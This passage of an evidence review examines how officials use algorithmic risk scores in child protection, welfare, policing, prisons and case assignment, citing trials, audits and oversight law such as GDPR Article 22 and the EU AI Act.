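The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The injury result does not meet that standard. The estimated fall in injury admissions was 29% in the August 2025 version of the paper and 21% in the February 2026 revision. The result for the combined index just meets the standard. Grimon and Mills had registered the index's six components in advance, but not the way they would combine them or the result for the worst 1%. Other ways of combining the components gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.100. All six components fell, so a real benefit seems more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

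The workers seem to have achieved this result by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not follow the score itself, since they investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. As with the two teams in the benefits office, random assignment gave both groups of children the same average risk at the start. Uninvestigated children later came to less harm when workers had the score, by 0.06 standard deviations on the harm index, so those workers must have left safer children alone. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score was available, compared with 6% when it was not.

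Choosing riskier children to investigate protects them only if the investigation itself helps. The trial is also indirect evidence that well-chosen investigations make children safer, because harm decreased across the whole group and not only among the uninvestigated children.

### What the score may have freed workers to do

Grimon and Mills propose that the score spared the team the tedious job of adding up a family's history, so they could concentrate on information the model lacked, such as what the caller had just reported and whether the family's situation had changed. There is some support for this in the notes. When teams had the score, they were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as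 those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The researchers measured attention by counting words of their choosing in hurried notes, which is a crude method. They also cannot rule out that seeing any number would have reminded workers to consider the family's history. A trial could test this by giving some teams a written summary of the history with no score, but nobody seems to have run one.

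### Could the score have decided alone?

No team in Colorado used the score alone to decide whom to investigate, because the law would not have allowed it. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They used the children whose workers did not have the score, and grouped them by whether the workers investigated and whether the child was in the top 30%. Where the workers' decision matched the 30% rule, hospital records already showed the outcome. Where workers investigated a child outside the top 30%, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit. Where workers did not investigate a child in the top 30%, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

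These assumptions favour the algorithm, since some of the children it would have left alone probably did benefit from a visit. Workers with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm across all realistic assumptions about how much a visit helps, but the difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract's claim that the combination would be more efficient than automation is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. The exercise also cannot show whether workers without the score would do better than the algorithm, because its assumptions guarantee that they will not.

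A second calculation matters more for agencies that require investigations above a threshold score, as Allegheny County did unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Among uninvestigated Colorado children with a score of 20, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. A mandatory rule might have protected some of the children whose workers could not see the score, but it would probably add little once workers can see it, and it would lead to more investigations.

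The evidence on fairness is also mixed. Decisions based on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than unaided workers' decisions did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. The score seems to have helped Black children with below-median scores. Unaided workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate them than other children with similar scores, and that gap nearly disappeared when workers had the score. However, the sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. The trial also suggested smaller gaps in harm between groups, but these changes were not statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported them as highly significant because of a software error.

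### Northampton and a county with fading effects

In a second trial, supervisors appear to have acted on the score more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*. Supervisors who received a score along with the usual records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services. Their decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

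| | Colorado | Northampton |
|---|---|---|
| Response to high scores | No more investigations than before | More services and foster-care placements |
| Likely mechanism | Better choices among children with similar scores | More help and intervention for children with high scores |
| Main evidence of benefit | Fewer hospital visits linked to maltreatment | Fewer later reports of maltreatment |

The two measures of benefit have different weaknesses. Hospital records do not depend on the agency's decisions, but most maltreatment never brings a child to hospital. Reports depend on somebody noticing and calling. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents a teacher might have reported, so later reports could fall even if placement did the child no good. But families who receive services meet more professionals who might report them, which would raise the number. In Colorado, Grimon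 and Mills found no significant change in later reports, and they warn that such counts are a noisy measure of children's welfare.

The trial supports the county's use of the score if the extra placements protected children, and the fall in later reports is some evidence that they did. More placements are not a benefit in themselves. If Northampton's model predicts removal, as the other two do, supervisors who remove more high-scoring children also make the model look more accurate.

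Haim and Vaithianathan found weaker effects in a large western county, where teams could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They estimated that the score reduced investigations of low-risk children by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical controls, and did not change decisions on high-risk children. The effect faded over time, even though teams recorded using the tool more often.

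Their estimates deserve much less weight than the two trials. Morning teams, which had the score, investigated 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, which seems inconsistent with a score that reduced investigations. The paper describes a comparison of morning and afternoon meetings before and after the tool arrived, but also reports that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible. It reports that use of the tool reduced later reports, although a separate table shows later reports for 56% of children where teams used it and 51% where they did not. In the paper's favour, its weak result runs against the interests of Vaithianathan, who develops tools of this kind.

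### Why these reviewers did better than most bail judges

The studies' results differ partly because they use different baselines. The bail study compared judges with an algorithm deciding alone, while the Colorado and Northampton trials compare officials who have a score with officials who do not. The Colorado workers did about as well as the algorithm alone, which is better than most of the judges did against theirs but much less impressive than the headline result.

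The choice of outcome may explain more. The judges' legal goal was to prevent the misconduct that the algorithm predicted, so the comparison evaluated the algorithm on the outcome it was built to predict. The Colorado algorithm predicted removal, but Grimon and Mills judged it by harm recorded in hospitals, which left workers more room to contribute. Haim and Vaithianathan judged decisions by whether those decisions predicted removal, and concluded that a rule based on the score would have outperformed staff. They suggest that agencies could investigate high-scoring cases by default and ask teams to justify exceptions. Grimon and Mills, using hospital records, found little to gain from requiring investigations at high scores. Neither study varied the outcome to test this explanation, but the same override could count as harmful in one and corrective in the other.

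Child-protection workers also had important information that the model lacked, above all the new report. The Colorado agency deliberately kept the model's inputs narrow, partly so that workers would see that their own diligence still mattered. But extra information is not enough by itself, because many bail judges also had it and used it badly. It may help more when officials know exactly what the score leaves out, as the Colorado workers did. No trial has compared tools that include the new report with tools that exclude it.

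Team discussion is a plausible explanation because a colleague can challenge a hunch. Grimon and Mills found greater gains in fairness on some measures in larger teams than in smaller ones, but no detectable difference in the reduction in harm. This is a weak test because the county did not assign team sizes at random and every team had at least two people. The western county also used teams, but its score had modest effects that faded.

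Staff involvement in design has even less support as an explanation. Local partners in Colorado agreed which facts the model would use, and the tool was meant to meet needs that workers had expressed. But partners in the western county also agreed on the facts for their model, and it had no lasting effect. Researchers would have to vary the design process between offices to learn whether it matters. The difference in baselines is documented, but the other explanations remain largely untested.

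### Civil rights and disability objections

Many critics object to scoring families, however well staff use the score. Haim and Vaithianathan cite Eubanks and Keddell, who see such tools as part of growing surveillance of the poor or as a technical answer to deeper problems. Public agencies hold more records on people who use public services, so a mother treated for depression through a public programme may leave a record that a wealthier mother with a private therapist does not. Haim and Vaithianathan also cite Eiermann's study of 121 counties, which found narrower racial gaps where agencies used these tools but possibly more intervention in low-income families. Eiermann studied tools that agencies use after opening an investigation.

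Allegheny's original model used behavioural health data, which also raises an objection about disability. CAI's *Predictive analytics in child welfare* reports that Allegheny families feared diagnoses were raising their scores without any evidence of maltreatment. CAI, a vendor, adds that a US Justice Department review held such tools to the same civil rights duties as any other government decision. Leaving out diagnoses may not resolve the objection, because a parent's use of related services can reveal similar information.

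Agencies have responded by changing the tools and opening them to scrutiny. The Colorado model leaves out race, ethnicity and disability, and the county shows the score only to the teams that choose whom to investigate, so investigators do not normally know it when they first visit a family. Allegheny County commissioned an ethical review and independent evaluations, and published its response to the review in *Ethical Analysis* (2017). Others have decided against using such tools, including Oregon, which dropped its own in 2022. The federal government has since become more favourable to them. FREOPP, a think tank, cites a 2026 brief in which the federal Administration for Children and Families describes how predictive risk modelling could improve child safety.

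Staff make the final decision, as agencies also point out, but this is a weak safeguard against the disability objection. Staff in Allegheny and Colorado saw a score without an explanation of what had raised it, so they could not tell when a parent's diagnosis had counted and discount it. Families are no better placed to object. In Colorado, parents often never learn that they were reported if the county decides not to investigate. If the authorities have removed disabled parents' children too readily in the past, a high score for a disabled parent may correctly predict removal. A worker who sets that score aside then makes a harmful override when judged against the model's target, but a corrective one if the agency's goal is to protect children without penalising their parents' disabilities.

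## Evidence from welfare, employment and policing

Bail judges and child-protection workers disagreed with their tools often enough for researchers to study the disagreements. Job counsellors in Poland, police officers in Spain and prison staff in Catalonia hardly ever did. Critics cite these three systems as proof that human review is a formality. They may be right, but a low override rate can also mean that the tool is usually right, that officials lack the power to change its output, or that they have already shaped it.

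### Poland's three profiles

Between 2014 and 2019, every Polish job centre had to sort unemployed people into three profiles, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated a score. The score determined the person's profile, which determined what help they could apply for. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% fell into the first profile, 65% into the second and 33% into the third. People in the third had the least chance of getting help. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be in that group, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

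The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that counsellors changed the profile in fewer than one case in a hundred, though they were allowed to. A counsellor who thinks a profile is meaningless may still leave it alone, because changing it takes time and doesn't benefit her. Trust in the tool is an unlikely explanation, since in the government's own evaluation 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

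Counsellors could also influence the result without overriding it. The interview questions sounded open, but counsellors had to match each reply to a fixed list, which offered 22 choices for a person's main obstacle to finding work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list from interviewees to prevent abuse. A counsellor who wanted a different profile could therefore pick a different answer without recording an override, so the override rate doesn't capture such cases.

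Poland's ombudsman challenged the system for profiling unemployed people in court, mainly because the government, not parliament, had decided which data it would use. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled on the challenge in June 2018, in *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*. Profiling had become a routine procedure by the time it ended a year later, according to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*.

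### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. When a woman reports an assault, an officer goes through a form with her and marks each risk factor as present or absent. A formula then produces a risk level. Women with higher levels get more protection, such as regular patrols, a place in a shelter or monitoring of the abuser (The Star, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025).

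Officers kept the risk level assigned by VioGén in 95% of cases, according to an unnamed 2014 study cited in AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The same figure appears in an external audit, Eticas Foundation's *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, and in a December 2025 report by ABC News. All three sources may be repeating one old measurement. If so, the figure predates two major revisions of the system and is weak evidence of what officers do now.

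Officers also could not lower the risk level, only raise it. Suppose VioGén rates 80 women in 1,000 too low and 150 too high. An officer who noticed every error could correct only the 80, so she would override 8% of the ratings even though 23% were wrong. Unlike the benefits officials who review only flagged claims, Spanish officers could find missed cases, but they could not remove false positives.

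A later change to the software suggests that many of the old levels understated the risk of a killing. Since March 2019 VioGén has made two calculations, one for the risk of another assault and one for the risk of a killing, and the second can raise the level automatically. The number of high-risk cases almost doubled, according to Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of the system. Officers who had accepted the old levels may have been right about the risk of another assault but wrong about the risk of death. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who advised on VioGén, thinks the system should be judged on new assaults because killings are so rare (about one woman in 10,000 is killed after reporting). AlgorithmWatch points out that an international convention in force in Spain requires the state to reduce the risk of death as well.

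The killings are the main reason for public concern. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that police in Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid in 2022, and that her husband killed her seven weeks later. A leaked document showed that 14 of the 15 women killed in 2014 after reporting their attacker had a low or unspecified risk level. However, if most women who report receive a low level, most deaths will occur among them even when the score is useful. Protection may also have prevented deaths among women with high levels. In a 2017 study by López Ossorio's team, VioGén's accuracy ranged from 0.66 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, which is at least as good as the American pretrial tools. The Star also reports that repeat attacks have fallen overall.

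Officers may have had little to add to the score. In 2017 the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two main police forces, had 654 officers in its specialist teams for women and children, fewer than one per station. Eticas found that 80% of the women it interviewed reported problems with VioGén. An officer needs to know what to look for to notice that a frightened woman has misunderstood a question and that the score may therefore be wrong.

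Spain replaced the system with VioGén-2 in October 2024, and a new police protocol took effect on 1 July 2025 (Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory, *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure*, 2025). The new version no longer rates anyone as "no risk" and calls for more detail from the police (StopVAW, *Spain*, 2025). Both changes build into the software some of the caution that had been left to officers' discretion.

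### Catalonia's RisCanvi

Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as whether a prisoner will commit a new violent crime. Psychologists, social workers and other staff enter the risk factors, and about a hundred "validators" check whether the resulting risk level fits. A prison official said around 2021 that validators agreed with the tool in "95% of cases, if not more", according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. This figure is the official's estimate of agreement with the risk level, and it does not measure how often staff or judges follow the tool when they decide on parole.

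The ratings that validators were agreeing with seem to have changed a great deal over time. An official report from 2014 found that the tool gave a medium or high rating to 77% of prisoners who reoffended and to 43% of those who did not. Of the prisoners with such a rating, 82% did not reoffend. AlgorithmWatch calls the 82% figure the false positive rate, but it is the false discovery rate. These figures imply that about 11% of all the prisoners reoffended.

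The consulting firm Dribia later audited the tool using data from 2015 to 2020. Martínez Cristóbal (*El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, 2026) reports that the full version missed 72% of violent reoffenders and the shorter screening version missed 84%. The auditors found that the department had set up the tool mainly to avoid labelling harmless prisoners as dangerous. The two reports may use different cutoffs between risk levels, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

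Martínez Cristóbal treats the missed cases as a serious defect, but they also result from a choice about which errors are worse. A department that cares most about not holding people needlessly will accept more false negatives, and a validator who raises many risk levels would undo that choice. Missing 72% of violent reoffenders is serious enough that somebody should have defended the choice in public.

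If 11% of prisoners reoffend violently and the tool misses 72% of them, as in the audit, it misses about 8 prisoners in every 100. A validator with perfect foresight would need to raise only those eight, so the 5% override rate implied by the 95% figure is not absurdly low. It would be reassuring only if the overrides fell on the right prisoners, and no published figures show whether they did.

Some evidence suggests that the tool affects decisions. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Validators almost always agree with the tool, so if experts working alone would have been stricter in more than a few cases, validators must sometimes be deferring to it. Whether this deference is harmful depends on how the public weighs a needless refusal of parole against a new crime.

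Accounts of the Dribia audit conflict on fairness. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality, whereas Martínez Cristóbal writes that it found worrying biases against foreigners, women and prisoners under 30. Both mention problems with younger prisoners. According to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025), the Catalan government says the audit confirmed the tool's predictive power. As of February 2025, the government planned to recalibrate the tool that year.

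Ara also reports that 79% of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time. Some had just arrived, and others' assessments had expired. An override rate covers only prisoners who have a score, so it excludes most of these people.

### Time, paperwork and blame

Martínez Cristóbal says Spanish officials rarely depart from a score because they have too many cases, have to write a report to justify disagreeing, and fear blame if they disagree and turn out to be wrong. Albright attributes the same fear to Kentucky judges. Martínez Cristóbal draws his account from laws, audits and other research, not from interviews, so it describes officials' incentives better than their motives.

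Workload explains better than fear of blame why officers using VioGén don't raise the risk level more often. They can only raise it, and doing so requires a written justification now and more patrols later. Fear of blame would lead them to raise it often, because nobody is likely to punish them for giving a woman too much protection. Blame could matter more in Catalonia, where it would make staff reluctant to release a prisoner whom the tool rates as high risk. If validators there raised far more levels than they lowered, that would suggest fear of blame, but the published estimate doesn't separate increases from reductions.

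Officials describe their own behaviour more favourably. Snow interviewed street-level bureaucrats for *From satisficing to artificing* and found that most combined the tool with their own judgement, which she calls "artificing". Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. How officials used a tool seemed to depend on how they regarded human judgement and on whether they understood the tool, saw value in it, could help modify it, and found that it matched their expectations.

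These interviews don't necessarily conflict with the 95% figures, since someone can agree with a score without deferring to it. But people may be reluctant to tell a researcher that they do whatever the computer recommends, and some may not notice that they do. Interviews are better evidence of what officials think a tool is for. Portela, Castillo and colleagues held focus groups as part of *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024), which tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The study's 2022 preprint reports that professionals rejected full automation but wanted the tool for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases.

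### Three Dutch experiments

Override counts and interviews cannot show whether people defer to a computer because it is a computer, because people might treat any expert's score the same way. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) tested this in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* by giving people the same advice and changing only its source.

Participants acted as members of a Dutch school board, a role that ordinary citizens can hold. Three teachers were finishing a trial year, and the board could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Half were told that an algorithm had produced the scores and half that consultants had, and both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation,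 so participants had to choose whether to rely on the score or the evaluation.

| Study | Participants | Dismissed the teacher with the lowest score: algorithm | Same, with consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often. The combined data from the first two studies are consistent with a modest preference for the algorithm, from 10.5% to at most about 15%, but not with a large one.

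The result doesn't show that participants were wise to override the score, because the experiment had no right answer to check their choices against. About 80% of them dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation, although they had read that the score was 95% accurate. Anyone who believed that figure had good reason to follow the score, so the result may reflect algorithm aversion or a general preference for words over numbers. Participants also saw the tool only once, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that people might defer more after long experience with a reliable system, as pilots do.

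The second and third studies also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person it concerns. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for half the participants and the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, for the other half. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc analysed only participants of Dutch descent, 792 in the second study and 1,203 in the third.

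| Share who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score | Dutch name | Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, everyone | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Study 2, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Study 2, consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Study 3, everyone | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| Study 3, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Study 3, consultants | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Citizens were more likely to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. The evidence is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.042 on the preregistered one-sided test and 0.083 on the usual two-sided test. Nearly all of the difference came from people advised by consultants, and among those advised by the algorithm it was only one percentage point. The study is therefore weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. It also can't show that an algorithm reduces the bias, because the gap between the two kinds of advice could be due to chance. The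 finding that Kentucky judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants is a better reason for concern, because the judges were making real decisions.

### Did a scandal change the civil servants' answers?

The pattern reversed among civil servants, who were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name. Based on the published estimates, a difference this large between the studies would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

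Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were reacting to the childcare benefits scandal, which had brought down the Dutch government a few weeks earlier and involved an algorithm that used nationality. About a third of participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take this as a sign that the scandal, rather than general distrust, made the others avoid the algorithm.

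That check is weaker than it looks. If both groups were split evenly between the two kinds of advice, about 3.6% of the better-informed civil servants followed the algorithm and 8.5% followed the consultants. This gap is wider than the one in the less-informed group, but the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Someone can also have heard of a scandal that toppled the government without knowing much about how public bodies use algorithms.

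The check also covers only the source of the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc don't report whether people who knew of the scandal treated the teacher with the Moroccan name differently from those who didn't, though their explanation of the reversal requires such a difference. If civil servants had learned from the scandal to distrust algorithms that disadvantage minorities, the name should have had a larger effect when the advice came from the algorithm. In the table, the effect was about the same for both sources of advice, at 3.2 and 3.6 percentage points. That fits a general wariness of discrimination better than a learned distrust of algorithms.

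The result could also reflect a wish to look unprejudiced. The civil servants belonged to a survey panel with links to the government and answered while discrimination by officials was in the news. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc accept that this explanation is plausible but prefer the view that the change was sincere. Their data can't separate these explanations, nor can they rule out that civil servants would have answered differently from citizens even before the scandal. Repeating the experiment with civil servants years later would help, since an effect of the news should fade over time, unlike an effect of their profession.

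### Human monitors in experiments

Experiments with known right answers can test whether people make advice better or worse when they change it. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, describes a 2021 experiment with 292 students at ETH, a leading technical university. The students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, using only a short profile of each person. They could take an estimate from a statistical model or from another human, and the researchers made sure the two estimates were almost identical.

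Students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. They also felt more confident in their predictions when they could adjust the estimate, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the least accurate estimates, and tended to change them less when they did.

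A likely reason is that the students and the model relied on the same profile. A profile that makes a weak student look strong leads both to overestimate that student, so the estimates that most need correcting look sensible. An official with information the model lacks would be more likely to notice the error, as the Colorado social workers did when they read the caller's new report. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reviewers who have only the model's information than about human review in general. It also suggests that managers face a trade-off, because letting staff change a tool's advice may persuade them to use it but then make the results worse.

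Reviewers also struggle to notice when a tool is unfair. In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2025), 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed discriminatory advice as readily as fair advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias when the system was fair, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. An agency that wants to catch a biased tool should probably compare overall results across groups, because bias rarely shows in a single case.

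In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments and found a similar pattern across many tasks. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve results when people were better than the system and worsen them when the system was better. This matches the bail study, in which most judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. The experiments were published between 2020 and 2023, before today's much stronger models, and an average over so many tasks is a poor guide to results in any one office.

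### Assigning cases in Peru

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, describe a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, which fines companies for breaking environmental rules. Managers had always decided which legal analyst would handle each case. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to do this, hoping to finish more cases before their deadlines and to share the work more evenly. In the experiment, the algorithm assigned cases to 56 analysts, and managers assigned cases to another 39. The two groups handled 1,405 cases in total.

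Analysts with the algorithm's lists were 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year than managers' analysts, who finished 44% of theirs. That amounts to about 42 fewer cases finished on time among the 833 in the algorithm's group. The estimate is uncertain. Its p-value is 0.07 on a test that reshuffles the analysts, and without adjusting for the characteristics of cases and analysts, it shrinks to 4.3 points and is no longer significant. The researchers found no sign in fines or appeals that either group made worse decisions.

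Managers seem to have done better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. When managers assigned the cases, an experienced analyst's cases were 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's, compared with 3 points when the algorithm assigned them. Almost all of the algorithm's shortfall was in complex cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute this to managers' private knowledge of their staff, such as who writes well and who is reliable under pressure. That may be part of it, but the experience they measured was in the agency's records, and the algorithm did not use it. The agency also ran the algorithm in June, before it had hired 34 of the analysts, so some cases were assigned to positions without knowing who would fill them. A later run that used experience might have closed much of the gap. The managers may also have had an unusual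 advantage, since the experiment left them with fewer analysts to consider.

For a random selection of cases, the agency also showed analysts a suggested completion date that they were free to ignore. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish those cases on time. Ferreira and Cermeño León report that the dates helped mainly when managers had assigned the cases, by 5.3 points compared with 0.5 when the algorithm had, and they recommend tools that support managers over ones that replace them. However, the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance, and the experiment did not include a group of managers who could correct the algorithm's lists.

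## What the law requires of reviewers, and who answers for errors

Peru's enforcement agency was free to run its experiment without anyone correcting the algorithm's lists. A public body that stops a benefit or refuses a visa usually has less freedom, because many countries' laws require a person to take part in such decisions. These laws rest on the idea of meaningful human involvement, which means that a review counts only if the official has the competence, information and authority to change the outcome. The laws differ in when they apply and in who must show that the review was meaningful.

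### Five legal tests

| Rule | When it applies | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | Significant decisions by computer alone | Weigh all the evidence and change the outcome | The public body |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, from December 2027 | Understand the system's limits, reverse its output and stop it | The developer for the design, the public body for staffing |
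| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Hear the person on request and reconsider | The public body |
| US federal memorandum M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Intervene, with suitable training | The agency |
| Canada's directive | Federal decisions with high or very high impact | Make the final decision | The department |

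The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face significant decisions made by a computer alone. It allows exceptions if the person consents, if a contract makes the automation necessary, or if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests. A welfare agency can therefore fully automate a decision if parliament has passed such a law. Where officials take part, Green notes that European regulators expect their oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The public body must be able to show that the oversight meets this standard. A claimant doesn't have to prove that nobody read her file, though she may struggle to find out enough to complain.

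The AI Act covers high-risk uses in fields such as benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reverse an output and stop the system. A public body that uses one must appoint overseers with the necessary training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these fields. Most developers will certify their own compliance, so a regulator's investigation may be the first outside check on the design.

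Britain rewrote its version of Article 22 in 2025. A decision now counts as automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, and anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Parliament did not define "meaningful", but ministers can do so by regulation. The new law also loosened the restriction on automation, so public bodies may now automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected, let them respond and provide a human review on request. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so they can apply to disability benefits.

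A memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025 requires American federal agencies to test a high-impact system before using it, train its operators, keep suitable human oversight and offer an appeal, though an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The memorandum does not bind the states and counties that run most of the courts and child-protection agencies described earlier. Spatola lists Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana among the states building their own rules, and warns that policymakers may "confuse human presence with human judgment".

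Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact. At the top two levels, the department must build in points at which people intervene, and a human must make the final decision. The department must also publish an impact assessment. The requirement for a human decision is clear, but an official can formally meet it by approving every recommendation.

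None of these rules plainly requires a public body to show that its reviewers correct more errors than they add. Most of them apply only to decisions with serious effects, and a flag that merely leads to an investigation may not count as one. If it doesn't, the rules give little protection against needless investigations.

### When following a score makes it the decision

A German case shows how a score can determine a decision even though a person signs it. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave it her score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the bank had made the decision.

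In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a low score. The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the bank could not explain a score it had not produced, and SCHUFA, the credit agency that produced it, would have no duty to explain it.

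The SCHUFA ruling concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain that it applies to a public body that both produces and uses a score. But its reasoning seems to apply there too. Polish counsellors changed fewer than one in a hundred profiles, and a court that followed SCHUFA might well have treated those profiles as automated decisions.

A high rate of agreement with the system is a good reason to investigate, but it would be a bad legal test, because Team B in the benefits office would pass easily and a careful official working with a very accurate model might fail. Regulators have come close to adopting such a test. Green cites guidance in which European data protection authorities and the British regulator warn that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the system too often. A court would learn more from planted test cases and provisional decisions than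 from agreement rates.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer or attach safeguards to them, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require meaningful human input. Only 23 of the 41 are proposed or enacted legislation. Ten of the 14 that stress discretion concern American criminal-justice tools or Allegheny County's child-protection model.

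Green argues that each approach fails. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. The right to ask for human review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom will not know they can ask. Discretion does not help if officials mostly override the wrong cases. No policy he found precisely defined meaningful input. The documents suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and consider all the evidence. But he cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

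Green's example of confused reasoning is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some.

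Green's larger complaint is that promising human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Officials and the public worry less about a tool's errors if they believe somebody will catch them. Agencies can also describe the same tool in two ways. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to notice the error.

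He proposes requiring agencies to justify a system before they use it. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, the agency would assess how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mostly or entirely decides | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps |
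| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

The agency would then have to test how people and the algorithm work together, first with members of the public and then with its own staff, and keep monitoring this after launch. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval after a public meeting before they use surveillance technology.

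### How the argument has held up

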